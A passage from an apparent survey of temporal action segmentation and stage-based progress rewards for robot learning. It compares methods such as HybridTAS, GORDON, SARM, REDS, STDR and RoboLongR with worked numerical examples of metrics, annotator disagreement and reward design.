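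Most research on dividing video starts from a fixed list of actions. *Improving Temporal Action Segmentation via Constraint-Aware Decoding* (Ee, Roy and colleagues, 2026) defines temporal action segmentation as dividing an untrimmed video into consecutive segments, each with a label from such a list. Fully supervised systems learn this from videos in which people have labelled every frame.

A typical system first uses a pretrained network to turn the video into a series of feature lists, often 15 per second. A second network then estimates the probability of each action at each moment. Consecutive frames with the same label become a segment.

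*Learning Action Hierarchies via Hybrid Geometric Diffusion* (Kaushik, Ratha and Govindaraju, 2026) presents HybridTAS, which generates the labels by diffusion. During training, HybridTAS adds random noise to the correct labels and learns to recover them using the video features. To label a new video, it starts from pure noise and removes the noise in 25 steps. Training also encourages each frame's representation to move outwards from the centre of a curved space, where it is general and uncertain, towards a point that represents a specific action. The labels therefore develop from coarse to fine, but the final output gives each frame only a single, specific action label.

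Some systems correct the labels afterwards. Ee and colleagues count how often one action follows another in the annotated videos and how long each action lasts. They then search for the most probable sequence of labels that fits these patterns. If "take cup" occurs 40 times and "pour milk" comes next 10 of those times, that transition has a confidence of 0.25. They treat any transition that never occurs in the annotated videos as impossible.

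This correction removes implausible fragments, but it can also remove evidence that a reward learner needs. If nobody in the annotated videos poured the milk before adding the tea bag, the program has to relabel part of any video in which someone does, even though that unusual order may be the clearest sign of what the person prefers. Gupta and colleagues rule out unseen transitions in a similar way.

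### How a good score can hide bad segments

Mitsuoka and Hotta (2026), in *Combining Boundary Supervision and Segment-Level Regularization for Fine-Grained Action Segmentation*, use the three standard measures:

- Frame accuracy is the share of frames with the correct label.
- The edit score compares the order of the segments and ignores their timing. It counts the insertions, deletions and substitutions that would turn the predicted list of labels into the true one, divides by the length of the longer list, and subtracts the result from 100%.
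- F1@50 counts a predicted segment as correct if it has the right label and overlaps a true segment by at least 50%. Overlap is the time the two segments share, divided by the total time that they cover together. F1 then combines the share of predicted segments that are correct with the share of true segments that the system found.

Suppose a 100-frame video shows someone taking a mug (20 frames), pouring water (50) and stirring (30). Program A mislabels five single frames, spread evenly through the pouring, as stirring. Program B also mislabels five frames, because it marks the start of stirring five frames late.

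| | Frame accuracy | Number of segments | Edit score | F1@50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Program A | 95% | 13 | 23% | 25% |
| Program B | 95% | 3 | 100% | 100% |

Program A breaks the pouring into six pieces. The longest lasts nine frames and overlaps the true segment by only 18%, so none counts as correct. A learner that treats the end of each segment as a subgoal would find 13 subgoals instead of three.

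Program B's perfect scores are also misleading. It could end the pouring segment 25 frames early, label those frames as stirring, and still score 100% on both segment measures. Subgoal learning depends on how far each boundary is from the true one, and none of the three measures gives that distance.

The same difference between the measures appears in real systems. On GTEA, a set of 28 first-person videos of simple kitchen tasks, HybridTAS labels 83.0% of frames correctly after one denoising step and 83.5% after 25. The extra steps join up fragmented actions, which raises the edit score from 75.3 to 95.2 and F1@50 from 78.4 to 90.8.

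HybridTAS scored higher than all 21 earlier systems in Kaushik and colleagues' comparison:

| Dataset | Action classes | Frame accuracy | Edit score | F1@50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50Salads | 17 | 90.6 | 89.4 | 88.4 |
| Breakfast | 48 | 80.2 | 81.1 | 68.1 |
| GTEA | 11 | 83.5 | 95.2 | 90.8 |

Mitsuoka and Hotta improved FACT, a system missing from that comparison, by adding a boundary detector and a penalty for uneven confidence within a segment. Their version labelled 85.3% of GTEA frames correctly, more than HybridTAS, but its F1@50 was only 81.4. The better choice therefore depends on whether the user needs correct frames or whole segments.

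### Coarse and fine labels for the same footage

For *EPFL-Smart-Kitchen-30*, Bonnetto, Qi and colleagues (2025) recorded 16 people cooking four recipes and had annotators label the same 29.7 hours at two levels of detail. The annotators marked 55,361 fine segments, such as "cut tomato", and 4,828 coarse ones from a list of six activities. On average, a minute of cooking contains about 31 fine segments and 2.7 coarse ones. Fine actions can overlap, so a person can cut a tomato, carry a knife and hold the tomato at once, but only one coarse activity can apply at a time.

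The best F1 score was 72.9 for the coarse activities, 35.0 for the verbs in the fine labels and 35.2 for the nouns. Coarse segmentation was clearly easier for these systems. Longer segments may be one reason, and another may be that the systems had to choose among only six activities at the coarse level, but among 31 verbs or 78 nouns at the fine level.

Labels can also become coarser in meaning. *Learning Probabilistic Embeddings for Unsupervised Action Segmentation* (2026) uses a version of 50Salads with 12 classes, in which "cut tomato" and "cut cheese" are both labeled "cut". When one directly follows the other, the boundary between them disappears. A reward learner that uses these labels can infer that someone wanted chopped ingredients, but not whether they wanted tomato or cheese.

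"Unsupervised" in that paper's title means the system learns without labelled frames. Its granularity still comes from the annotators, because the researchers set the number of action clusters for each activity to the number of actions in the human labels. *Action100M* (2026) avoids choosing one level of granularity by dividing each video into a tree, in which long steps contain shorter motions, and generating captions for every part. The designer of a reward learner could use such a tree, but would still have to decide which level supplies the subgoals.

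### How far annotators agree

All the scores above treat the human labels as correct, yet people often disagree about where an action starts and ends. In *Trespassing the Boundaries*, Moltisanti, Wray and colleagues (2017) found that two segments labelled "cut pepper" in the same dataset lasted 3 and 80 seconds. The shorter one showed a single slice, and the longer one ran from picking up the knife until the whole pepper was cut. Across three datasets, "pour" could include fetching and putting down the bottle, or cover only the pouring.

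When five people marked the same actions knowing only the name of each action, their segments overlapped by 63% on average. Two four-second segments overlap by this much when one starts 0.9 seconds after the other. A different group, who followed explicit rules about the phases of an action, reached 83%.

Other studies found similar disagreement. In *Diagnosing Error in Temporal Action Detectors* (2018), 168 online workers marked new boundaries for actions in a large video collection, and their agreement score was 64.1%. In *What Actions are Needed for Understanding Human Actions in Videos?* (2017), Sigurdsson, Russakovsky and Gupta found that new labels overlapped the originals by an average of 72.5% in videos of home activities and 58.7% in sports videos. In the home videos, only 76.1% of the new segments overlapped the originals by more than half, the threshold F1@50 uses to score models.

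Sigurdsson and colleagues also found that annotators agreed better on longer activities (a correlation of 0.50), so finer labels are likely to have less reliable boundaries. The annotators were less consistent about where an activity ended (a median error of 1.4 seconds) than where it began (0.9 seconds), which matters for reward learning because subgoal rewards usually depend on the end.

*When Did It Happen?* (Ignat et al., 2022) reports much higher agreement between two of the researchers, from 0.78 to 0.90. These figures do not contradict the lower ones, because they are values of Krippendorff's alpha, which compares the differences between annotators with the overall variation in the times. When the actions are spread over several minutes, an error of two seconds hardly affects alpha, although it can remove most of the overlap between two short segments.

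Datasets also differ in how much agreement they require between annotators. *HD-EPIC* (2025) uses at least three annotators per action and requires a minimum agreement of 0.3. Its published formula averages each annotator's overlap with every annotator, including themselves. With three annotators, the average is at least a third even if none of their segments overlap, so the threshold would exclude nothing unless the researchers left out the self-comparison in practice. Bonnetto and colleagues instead trained their annotators until each had an F1 score above 0.9 against labels that two of the researchers had made.

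Under their rules, for instance, "grab" starts when the hand begins to reach and ends when it touches the object. Such rules make labels consistent, which helps systems that learn from them. When Moltisanti and colleagues shifted the boundaries of test segments, keeping at least 50% overlap with the originals, one recognition system's accuracy fell from 93.5% to 83.8% on the dataset with the tightest labels. But a consistent boundary isn't necessarily one that mattered to the cook, who may have decided to fetch the mug long before reaching for it.

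### Coarse and fine boundaries for viewers

Psychologists ask people to divide a video without giving them a list of actions. In *The metacontrol of event segmentation*, viewers watched the short film *The Red Balloon* and pressed a key whenever one meaningful unit ended and another began. One group had to make the units as small as possible, and the other could choose any size.

Viewers adjust easily to such instructions. In *IBES*, they marked an average of 4.6 coarse and 12.0 fine segments in one video, and 6.1 and 18.1 in another. Each coarse segment therefore corresponds to between two and three fine ones, compared with more than eleven in Bonnetto and colleagues' kitchen study. "Coarse" and "fine" have no fixed meaning across studies.

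To measure agreement, researchers usually divide the video into one-second intervals and correlate each viewer's key presses with the share of other viewers who pressed in each interval. The number of times a viewer presses can itself affect this correlation, so *Dynamic data visualizations as events* rescales it from 0 to 1, where 0 is the lowest correlation possible for that number of presses and 1 is the highest. If these limits are −0.1 and 0.7, a correlation of 0.3 becomes an agreement of 0.5.

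Coarse and fine boundaries tend to align. *The relationship between event boundary strength and pattern shifts* describes earlier research in which one group marked coarse units, another marked fine ones, and the two sets of boundaries matched in time. Using separate groups is important because the boundaries are certain to align if the same person divides a video into events and then divides those into smaller ones, as one researcher did in *The semantic structure of events consistently influences episodic memory recall over time*.

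Some alignment also happens by chance. In a two-minute film with 18 well-spaced fine boundaries, a randomly placed coarse boundary has a 45% chance of falling within 1.5 seconds of one of them, so alignment is informative only if it exceeds the level expected by chance for that number of boundaries.

In *Large-scale narrative events in popular cinema*, viewers of six feature films marked more boundaries at scene breaks than within scenes, a fairly large difference (d = 0.70). We would expect this if large events share their boundaries with the smaller events inside them. However, scene breaks involve a change of place or time, a much clearer signal than anything in continuous footage of someone cooking.

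Alignment between coarse and fine boundaries suggests that a reward learner can often produce a coarse description by deleting fine boundaries instead of drawing new ones. It doesn't establish that people organise actions in a hierarchy, because viewers asked for coarse units may mark only the strongest boundaries. *The relationship between event boundary strength and pattern shifts* also found that boundaries more viewers agreed on received higher strength ratings from a separate group, and it acknowledges that granularity and strength are hard to separate. These experiments also recorded only the viewers' boundaries, and didn't ask the person in the film when they had moved on to a new goal.

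### Cutting where a learned reward changes

Protopapa, Buoso and colleagues (2026), in *GORDON*, find boundaries with a learned reward. Their simulated robot arm learns tasks such as opening a box and putting two shoes in it, each from 25 videos that contain no record of the arm's actions. A network turns the objects in each frame, and the distances between them, into a point z in an abstract space. It learns to place matching moments from different demonstrations close together. The reward is highest near the average final state of the demonstrations:

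$$r_t = -\lVert z_t - z_{\text{goal}} \rVert$$

Over a demonstration, this reward tends to rise in steps, for instance when an object goes into a container. GORDON cuts the demonstration where the reward's gradient changes significantly, so nobody has to set the number of segments. It then trains a new network, reward and policy for each segment, using the average of the segment's final frames as the goal. A controller runs the policies in order.

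With GORDON, the robot completed the four long tasks 74.4% of the time on average. When people chose the subtasks and designed a reward for each, the average was 49.0%, and a single designed reward for the whole task never led to success. Dividing the tasks clearly helped, but the two methods that did so differ in both their boundaries and their rewards, so comparing them cannot show that GORDON's boundaries were better. The direct evidence on the boundaries is a set of plots for three of the four tasks, in which the cuts fall close to the subtask endings recorded by the simulator. Protopapa and colleagues give no average error for the cuts.

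The method is circular, because the first reward determines the segments and the segments determine the later rewards. A change that doesn't affect the first reward cannot produce a boundary. GORDON leaves the robot out of its description of the scene so that the arm's movements don't dominate the reward. The reward therefore stays flat while the arm reaches for a shoe, even if the arm switches to the other shoe halfway. This switch is the video equivalent of a change of intention that doesn't change the motion.

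The first reward could also create boundaries of its own. Once an object has moved, GORDON doubles its weight in the description until the end. In a scene with two objects, the moved object's share of the total weight rises from a half to two thirds. This reweighting alone can change the reward, so a cut may mark the moment an object started to move, whether or not the movement was progress.

One misplaced boundary can alter a subgoal reward. Suppose a robot has to open a drawer and put something in it. The drawer opens by half a centimetre per frame and is fully open, at 30 cm, after 60 frames. For simplicity, the network represents the scene only by how far the drawer is open. If every cut falls at frame 60, the first goal is 30 cm.

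If the first reward levels off too soon and every cut falls at frame 50, the goal becomes 25 cm. A fully open drawer has a reward of −5, the same as a drawer open 20 cm, so the robot learns to stop at 25 cm. The next policy starts with a partly open drawer. GORDON trains each policy from a range of starting states, so this policy may learn to finish opening the drawer. If it doesn't, the object may not fit.

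A single bad cut matters much less. If only one of the 25 demonstrations is cut ten frames early, the average goal is still 29.8 cm. But larger numbers of random errors do not necessarily cancel out. If half the cuts are ten frames early and half are ten frames late, the average is 27.5 cm, because the drawer stays at 30 cm once it is open. If the object is also already 4 cm off the table in the late frames, the average goal places the object 2 cm in the air above a partly closed drawer, a state that no demonstration contains.

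GORDON is especially sensitive to the last few frames because it also trains a classifier to recognise success, using the final 3% of frames as positive examples. In a segment of 100 frames, placing the end boundary three frames early replaces all of these examples. In the shoe-packing task, the robot succeeded 81.5% of the time with the classifier's bonus and never without it.

The circularity does not undermine the success rates, because the simulator checks whether the task is complete without using the segments. The robot succeeded 95.0% of the time in the drawer task, so any boundary errors were small enough to tolerate. It succeeded only 56.2% of the time when it had to take the shoes out of the box. Protopapa and colleagues attribute this to the task's need for precise placement, but poor boundaries could also have contributed. They could test this by training the same rewards on the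 simulator's subtask endings, or by moving the boundaries by known amounts and measuring the effect on success.

HALIDE, the method for tutoring data, revises its segments after each new reward, which could correct an early mistake or reinforce it. Reward models trained on human-annotated stages avoid this feedback loop, but they inherit the annotators' disagreements.

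## Progress rewards learned from segmented video

Once people have marked the stages of a task in a set of videos, a network can learn to score any moment by how far the task has advanced, usually from 0 at the start to 1 at completion. A robot can use this progress reward while it practises, or to decide which parts of its training data to copy most closely. These methods assume that the demonstrator wanted to finish the task and that later moments are better than earlier ones. They do not compare the demonstrator's choices with a set of alternatives, as the Boltzmann model does, so the description of behaviour affects the reward through the scores given to the training frames.

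### Elapsed time and stage shares

The simplest progress label is elapsed time, which gives frame t of a recording with T frames a score of t/T. Chen, Yu and colleagues (2025) point out in *SARM* that this works badly when demonstrators divide their time differently. Suppose two people each take 100 seconds to flatten and fold a shirt. One finishes flattening after 20 seconds, while the other starts with a more crumpled shirt and finishes flattening after 80. The two flattened shirts look the same, but one scores 0.2 and the other 0.8.

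SARM, short for stage-aware reward modeling, uses stages to remove this difference. Annotators divide every recording into the same K stages, and a program calculates the average share of a recording that each stage takes up:

$$w_k = \text{average over all recordings of } \frac{\text{length of stage } k}{\text{length of the recording}}$$

A frame in stage k then has the score

$$\text{score} = w_1 + \dots + w_{k-1} + w_k\,\tau$$

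where τ rises steadily from 0 to 1 during the stage. Flattening takes up 20% of one recording and 80% of the other, so its average share is 50%, and both flattened shirts score 0.5.

A network trained on elapsed time could in principle also predict 0.5. If it minimises squared error and cannot tell the two flattened shirts apart, its best prediction is the average of their labels. SARM's formula calculates this average in advance, so the network doesn't have to learn it from conflicting examples. This helps most when there are few demonstrations, or when the network can pick up on irrelevant signs that a person is slow.

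Chen and colleagues used two lists of stages for folding a T-shirt, a five-stage "sparse" list and an eight-stage "dense" one. The table gives each stage's average share of the time.

| Part of the task | Sparse labels | Dense labels |
|---|---|---|
| Fetch the shirt | 5% + 5% | 9% |
| Flatten it | 25% | 26% |
| Fold it | 55% | 15% + 13% + 8% + 9% + 9% |
| Put it in the corner | 10% | 11% |

A flattened shirt scores 0.35 with either list. Because the shares add up, splitting a stage into smaller ones doesn't change the score at its beginning or end. By contrast, *Stage-Transition Dense Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) presents STDR, a method that gives every stage an equal share. Under that rule, a flattened shirt would score 3/5, or 0.60, with the sparse list and 2/8, or 0.25, with the dense one. A designer who described the folding in more detail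 would therefore make flattening count for less, much as listing extra routes around a table changes how much people seem to like the other side.

Finer stages change SARM's scores between the shared boundaries. Suppose someone folds for 55 seconds and spends 30 of them on the first fold because the cloth keeps slipping. After that fold, the sparse label is 0.35 + 0.55 × 30/55, or 0.65, while the dense label is 0.50. Elapsed time still determines the score within a stage, so labels for the same state can differ by up to the stage's whole share, which is 0.55 for folding with the sparse labels and 0.15 for the first fold with the dense ones.

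The shares also reflect how long people took on each step, not how much they cared about it. Putting the shirt in the corner gets a share of about 0.10 because it is quick, even if the owner thinks a shirt left in the middle of the table is useless.

### Two sets of labels for different shirts

SARM has two models. A stage model estimates which stage the robot is in, and a second model takes that stage as input and estimates how much of it is complete. The formula above combines their outputs into one score. Both models receive the first frame of the recording, eight later frames taken one second apart, and the robot's joint positions. Some training clips end with a few earlier frames in reverse order, which teaches the models that progress can fall.

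To test SARM on behaviour it had not been trained on, Chen and colleagues recorded 36 robot attempts, of which 12 succeeded, 12 partly succeeded and 12 failed. They then classified the attempts using only the predicted progress. An attempt counted as a success if its final progress was above 0.8 and its average over the last third was above 0.6. They separated partial successes from failures at the median progress of the unsuccessful attempts. The score is the number of correct classifications minus the number of wrong ones, divided by 36, so random guessing gives about −0.33.

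| Training labels | Demonstrations collected | Correct | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dense only | 200 | 20 of 36 | 0.11 |
| Sparse only | 500 | 32 of 36 | 0.78 |
| Both | 700 | 35 of 36 | 0.94 |

This comparison doesn't isolate the effect of granularity, though the results seem to favour coarse labels. The two label sets cover different demonstrations, and the sparse set is larger and more varied. Chen and colleagues attribute the poor result with dense labels to the smaller, less diverse dataset. The combined model also had more demonstrations than either of the others, and it beat the sparse-only model by just three attempts.

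Their other measure, the squared error on human demonstrations, has the further problem that they tested the three models on different recordings. They tested each single-label model on recordings from the other set, and the combined model on recordings from both sets. The error was 0.027 with dense labels, 0.013 with sparse labels and 0.009 with both.

A cleaner experiment would train two models on the same 200 recordings, one with the dense list's eight stages and the other with four. This would need no new annotation. The dense list mostly subdivides the sparse one, so merging its five folding stages into one would produce the coarser labels.

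### How much the stages helped a robot fold

Chen and colleagues then used SARM to train a two-armed robot. They started from Pi0, a pretrained robot policy, and 200 hours of people folding shirts by remote control. Ordinary behaviour cloning copies every recorded action with equal weight. Their alternative, reward-aligned behaviour cloning, weights actions by how much predicted progress changes over 25 actions, or about 0.8 seconds. Actions get no weight if predicted progress falls, full weight if it rises by more than 0.01, and partial weight in between. A gain of 0.01 per 25 actions is the pace of a demonstration that lasts about 83 seconds, which only about the fastest 5% achieved.

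Stage labels make this weighting more selective. With elapsed-time labels, progress in a 100-second recording rises by 0.008 over every 25 actions, so the weights depend only on the recording's total length. For the person who flattened a shirt in 20 seconds and folded it in 80, stage labels raise progress by 0.021 per 25 actions during flattening and 0.005 during folding. The robot therefore copies the quick flattening with full weight and the slow folding with less.

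The table shows how many times each of the four trained policies succeeded in 12 trials. ReWiND is an earlier progress model that uses elapsed-time labels and has no stages.

| Training method | Data | From a flat shirt | From a crumpled shirt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copy everything equally | 200 hours | 1 (8%) | 0 (0%) |
| Copy only recordings under two minutes | 20 hours | 7 (58%) | 0 (0%) |
| Weight actions with ReWiND | 200 hours | 6 (50%) | 3 (25%) |
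| Weight actions with SARM | 200 hours | 10 (83%) | 8 (67%) |

The largest gains came from weighting the data rather than leaving it unweighted, which raised the success rate from 8% to 83% with flat shirts and from 0% to 67% with crumpled ones. These gains include the benefit of any sensible way of selecting data. Just discarding the slow recordings raised the rate with flat shirts to 58%, although it didn't help with crumpled ones.

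The comparison with ReWiND is better evidence about stages, because both policies used the same recordings and the same weighting rule. But their progress models differ in both labels and architecture. Two equally good policies, run for 12 trials each, would also differ by at least as much as 8 successes to 3 about one time in ten. Comparing the four policies can't show how many stages to use, because only one of them used stages.

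### Motor primitives shared across tasks

SARM needs a new list of stages and new annotations for every task. In *SARM2*, Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026) replace these lists with 21 action primitives, such as "place", "fold", "wrap" and "press". They chose the primitives from 200 hours of recordings of 100 tasks. The primitives cover more than 90% of that time, and a further class covers the rest. A classifier trained on three hours of video per class identifies the current primitive from about the last six seconds.

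A separate value model then estimates progress from the video, the task name and the predicted primitive. Its final part contains ten small networks, called experts, and a component called a gate chooses which two to use at a time. Similar primitives, such as "wrap" and "roll", share a gate, so the model can calculate progress differently for turning movements than for placing ones.

A shared vocabulary carries less information about progress than a list of stages does. In the sparse T-shirt list, stage five means that the task is nearly finished. "Pick", by contrast, can be the first movement of a task or one of the last, so the value model has to work out the position in the task by other means. Its training label is the remaining time as a share of the total, written as a negative number:

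$$r_t = -\frac{T-t}{T} = \frac{t}{T} - 1$$

This label is elapsed time again, minus 1. The two flattened shirts would have labels of −0.8 and −0.2, which is the inconsistency that SARM removed. Chen and colleagues chose this label because it made the model easier to fine-tune on robot attempts of different lengths. Knowing the current movement can therefore help SARM2's network predict progress, but it doesn't correct the labels.

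They tested the model on ten tasks and removed parts of it to see what each contributed. The table gives each version's squared error on human demonstrations and the number of robot attempts, out of 36, that it classified correctly.

| Version | Error | Folding shorts | Cleaning a whiteboard |
|---|---|---|---|
| No stage estimator, one gate | 0.034 | 28 | 28 |
| Stage estimator, one gate | 0.026 | 29 | 24 |
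| Stage estimator, a gate for each group | 0.020 | 33 | 30 |

Removing the stage estimator raised the error from 0.020 to 0.034, but this also removed the separate gates, which need the estimator's output. The middle row shows that the estimator accounts for a little over half of the difference. By itself, it made little difference to the classification of folding attempts, and the version with it did worse on the whiteboard. The estimator also adds training data, from its own 66 hours of labelled segments. These results support telling a progress model which movement is under way, but they don't compare larger units with smaller ones.

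A shared vocabulary is promising mainly because it could work for new tasks. *SARM2* doesn't test this for the value model. One appendix describes five of the ten tasks as held out, but the full model trained on all ten. Another version trained only on the five more familiar tasks, and the paper reports no score for that version on the other five. The classifier's accuracy on new recordings of the ten tasks averaged 85%, ranging from 98% for folding a T-shirt to 58% for putting away an umbrella. Adding the five unusual tasks to the training data reduced the error on the familiar ones from 0.010 to 0.006, which is some evidence that tasks help one another.

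In *Subtask-Aware Visual Reward Learning from Segmented Demonstrations*, Kim, Heo and colleagues (2025) tested their method, REDS, on unseen tasks. They trained a reward on opening a door, opening a drawer and closing a drawer. Then, without training it further, they used it to teach simulated robots to close a door and a window, changing only the written descriptions of the stages. The robots learned about as well as with a reward trained on the target task, and sometimes better. However, the new tasks closely resembled the old ones, because they also consisted of grabbing a handle, moving it and holding it in place.

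A robot improved greatly over three rounds of practice with SARM2's scores as rewards. It went from 7 to 12 successes out of 12 at folding shorts that started flat, from 4 to 8 out of 12 when they started crumpled, and from 10 to 18 out of 20 at cleaning a whiteboard. A robot that started from the same policy but used Robometer, a general-purpose reward model fine-tuned on the same data, reached 10 with flat shorts, 5 with crumpled shorts and 13 at the whiteboard.

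Before this practice, the researchers spent two to three hours per task labelling about 100 robot attempts. They marked each segment as fast progress, slow progress, adjustment or mistake. In some attempts the robot held the whiteboard by an unstable part of its stand. They labelled these segments as adjustment, which has a reward of zero, even though the board got cleaner, and the robot stopped using that grip. The reward therefore reflects how the annotators wanted the task done as well as how much progress the robot made.

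Crumpled shorts remained difficult partly because flattening takes many small attempts. Chen and colleagues report that the model could not reliably detect whether each attempt had made the cloth flatter, so the reward stayed level or fluctuated during that stage. A reward model needs to measure progress within a stage as well as identify the stage.

### Rewards for stages and for progress within them

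Several experiments test this by removing either the coarse or the fine part of a reward. REDS starts from a coarse reward, taking the number of the current stage as the true reward at each moment. It trains a network to produce scores that correlate with the stage number. An additional training term penalises the network unless its score rises by at least 0.05 between an earlier and a later frame of a demonstration, which gives the robot some guidance within each stage.

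When Kim and colleagues left out that term, simulated robots learned to open a door and a drawer much less successfully. The demonstrations, stage boundaries and network all stayed the same, so this is one of the cleanest comparisons available. It shows that a reward for finishing stages works better with a finer signal within each stage.

The other REDS results involve more than one change. A real robot learning to attach a table leg completed an average of 1.10 stages before practising with REDS and 2.45 afterwards. With two competing rewards, the average rose only from 1.10 to 1.25 and from 1.05 to 1.10. Those rewards came from entirely different methods, so REDS's larger gain can't be credited to the stages alone.

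In its comparison on folding, *SARM* reports a score of 0.16 for REDS. But the accompanying counts show that REDS classified 27 of the 36 attempts correctly, which would give it a score of 0.50, the same as ReWiND.

STDR adds the two kinds of reward together. If a robot has completed k of K stages and a fraction p of the current one, its reward is

$$R = \frac{k + p}{K}$$

A robot halfway through the third of four stages therefore receives a reward of 0.625, and success gives a reward of 1. A vision-language model, rather than a human, divides 30 demonstrations of each task into stages, and the researchers set K to a typical number of segments.

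Yang and colleagues tested each part alone on opening a window and pressing a button, with four training runs per condition. With only the stage reward, robots learned more slowly and less consistently, although they eventually did well at the window task. With only a progress score for the whole task, they learned but ended with a lower success rate. The stage-only test changes little besides the detail of the reward, but the progress-only test also removes the network that recognises stages and a safeguard that resets the reward when the scene looks unfamiliar. Both tasks are short, so the results are weak evidence about long tasks.

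The stage reward also depends on recognising the end of a stage correctly. For tasks that involve picking things up, STDR separately checks that the gripper is holding the object. Without this check, the reward moved on to the next stage too early, and robots often moved an empty gripper to the target.

*Dual-Granularity Contrastive Reward via Generated Episodic Guidance for Efficient Embodied RL* (Liu, Li et al., 2026) also combines a coarse and a fine reward, but uses the words differently. Its method, DEG, fine-tunes a video generator on three to five expert videos. At the start of each attempt, the generator produces a video of the task being completed from the robot's current position. The coarse reward is the increase in similarity between the robot's view and a target frame in this video. Once the similarity exceeds a loose threshold, usually 0.85, the target moves four frames ahead.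 The fine reward requires a much closer match, usually 0.98, but accepts any frame after the last one matched. It equals the number of the matched frame.

With only the coarse reward, a simulated robot learned the general movement for opening a drawer but failed to hook the handle. With only the fine reward, it could grasp the handle but did not follow the rest of the movement. Robots learned best with both. Liu and colleagues used the same videos throughout, but their two rewards differ in how strictly they match frames, whether they enforce an order and how their values are calculated. Neither reward divides the task into longer or shorter units, so the experiment tests precision more than granularity in the sense of unit size.

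### Different partitions for the reward and the policy

A robot can also use stages outside its reward, for example as an input to its policy that indicates which part of the task to work on. In *RoboLongR*, Chen, Cao and colleagues (2026) ask whether the reward and the policy should use the same stages. They train a progress reward on 88 simulated tasks and use it to teach a robot 18 others, after 20 demonstrations of each new task.

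For the policy, RoboLongR uses a short list of stages that all demonstrations of a task share, such as reach, grasp, lift, transport and place. For the reward, it divides each demonstration separately. Training starts with uniform segments and labels equal to the square of elapsed time. A second round places boundaries where the predicted progress curve bends sharply, so demonstrations of the same task can have different numbers of segments.

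| Segments for the reward | Stages for the policy | Average success |
|---|---|---|
| Adapted to each demonstration | Shared list | 31.8% |
| Shared list | Shared list | 29.8% |
| Adapted to each demonstration | Adapted to each demonstration | 30.4% |

Separate partitions did best, as one might expect. A policy needs a label to mean the same thing in every demonstration, whereas the reward can benefit from boundaries that follow the pace of a particular recording. But the advantage is only 1.4 to 2.0 percentage points, which is suggestive evidence at best. With 150 evaluation trials per task, random variation in the trials alone gives each difference a standard error of about 1.2 points, and variation between training runs adds to that.

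The comparison keeps the demonstrations and the amount of practice the same, but it doesn't isolate granularity either. It varies the whole partition, including where the boundaries fall and whether demonstrations share them, and the adapted segments are not always shorter than the shared stages. The ablations of REDS and STDR come closer, but they compare a reward with detail within its stages to one with none. None of these six methods has been tested with different numbers of stages on the same videos with everything else unchanged.

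The way a robot uses a progress score can matter more than the partition. SARM's weighting depends on the increase in progress. RoboLongR instead gives the robot the score as a reward at every step and ends the attempt without a bonus when the robot succeeds. With its discount factor of 0.99, a robot that waits at a score of 0.9 for 100 steps collects about 57, while one that finishes immediately collects at most 1. *RoboLongR* acknowledges that its reward can favour staying close to completion. Rewarding increases in progress would remove this incentive, because waiting would add no reward.

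### Loops, optional steps and alternative orders

SARM's formula assumes that every demonstration goes through the same stages once, in the same order. For shirt folding, Chen and colleagues ensured this by discarding recordings that lacked the complete sequence. They also excluded recordings with serious mistakes. The good results on shirts therefore don't show how well the method works on demonstrations with other sequences.

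Their second task, unloading dishes from a rack, is a better test. The robot lifts a dish, sometimes passes it to its other arm, places it on the table, then repeats this with the next dish. SARM classified 30 of 36 attempts correctly and ReWiND 28, compared with 35 and 27 on shirts, so the advantage of using stages was much smaller. Repetition may not be the reason, because dishes are also rigid and take less time. SARM still tracked progress steadily while a person unloaded eight dishes in a row. Its access to the first frame probably helped, because comparing that frame with the current one shows how many dishes have left the rack.

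An optional step creates a jump in the labels of demonstrations that skip it. Suppose half of the demonstrations spend 40% of the time lifting, 20% on a handover and 40% placing, while the other half have no handover and spend 50% lifting and 50% placing. The average shares are 45%, 10% and 45%, so in a demonstration without a handover, the label jumps from 0.45 to 0.55 between two frames. A robot that weights actions by their gain in progress would give full weight to the action at that moment, whether or not it was done well.

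Repetition is easier to describe with a shared vocabulary, since "pick" can occur any number of times. Four of SARM2's ten tasks are loops: putting plates in a bin, putting plates in a rack, pulling out plugs and sweeping up scraps of paper. The classifier was 79% to 91% accurate on these, and did worse on putting away an umbrella and on setting a table (71%). But recognising the movement isn't enough to tell how many plates are left. The published errors in estimated progress are averages over five tasks, so they don't show whether progress was harder to estimate on loops.

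Fixed stages work worst for tasks that people can do in several orders. Suppose the stages for setting a table are the plate, the glass and the cutlery, each with an equal share of the score. If someone starts with the glass, the score starts at 0.33 and rises to 0.67, then drops to 0 when they pick up the plate, although they have done nothing wrong. Adding up the shares of the completed stages would solve this, because the score would be 0.33 after the first item, whether that was the glass or the plate. The model would then need a record of completed stages, like the one in HIRL, or a view of the table showing what is already there.

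Yang and colleagues acknowledge that STDR is less suitable for tasks whose steps can be done in a different order. REDS has a similar difficulty when a robot recovers from a mistake. When REDS automatically labels a robot's imperfect attempts, once the video no longer matches the current stage well enough, it assigns the rest of the attempt to that stage. A robot that drops a table leg, picks it up and carries on therefore gets no credit for the later stages.

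A robot can skip frames under DEG's fine reward, but it earns more by following the generated video closely. A robot that matched all 250 frames in turn would receive 1 + 2 + … + 250, or 31,375, while one that reached the goal by another route and matched only the last frame would receive 250.

RoboLongR deals with the order of steps more directly. If a robot is supposed to put an object in a drawer and then close it, closing the empty drawer looks like the end of the task, so a reward based on appearance can be high even though the robot never put the object inside. During training, RoboLongR swaps neighbouring segments of some demonstrations and sets the progress label to zero from the first misplaced segment onwards. Its network also has a memory, so its predictions can depend on steps that are no longer visible.

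The swaps had a much larger effect than the choice of partition. Without them, average success fell from 31.8% to 24.3%. On 180 new demonstrations, the reward was higher for the original than for a version with swapped segments 90% of the time, compared with 55% for ReWiND. RoboLongR's success rate exceeded ReWiND's by 14.2 percentage points on nine tasks that physically require a strict order, such as opening a drawer before filling it, but by only 4.2 points on nine tasks with a more flexible order. The two groups of tasks also differ in the movements they require.

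When the steps of a task can be done in more than one order, a swapped demonstration may still be valid. Suppose half of the demonstrators place the glass before the plate and the other half place the plate first. RoboLongR keeps all the originals and adds swapped copies of about half of them. For every two genuine demonstrations of "glass, then plate", there is one swapped copy in the same order with a label of zero. If the network cannot detect the cut in the video, its best prediction after the swap point is two thirds of the correct progress, for both orders. *RoboLongR* acknowledges that swapping can penalise valid orders and successful recoveries. A designer could avoid this by specifying which steps must come before others and swapping only those, but someone would have to do this for every task.

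## Tokens, segments and whole answers in language models

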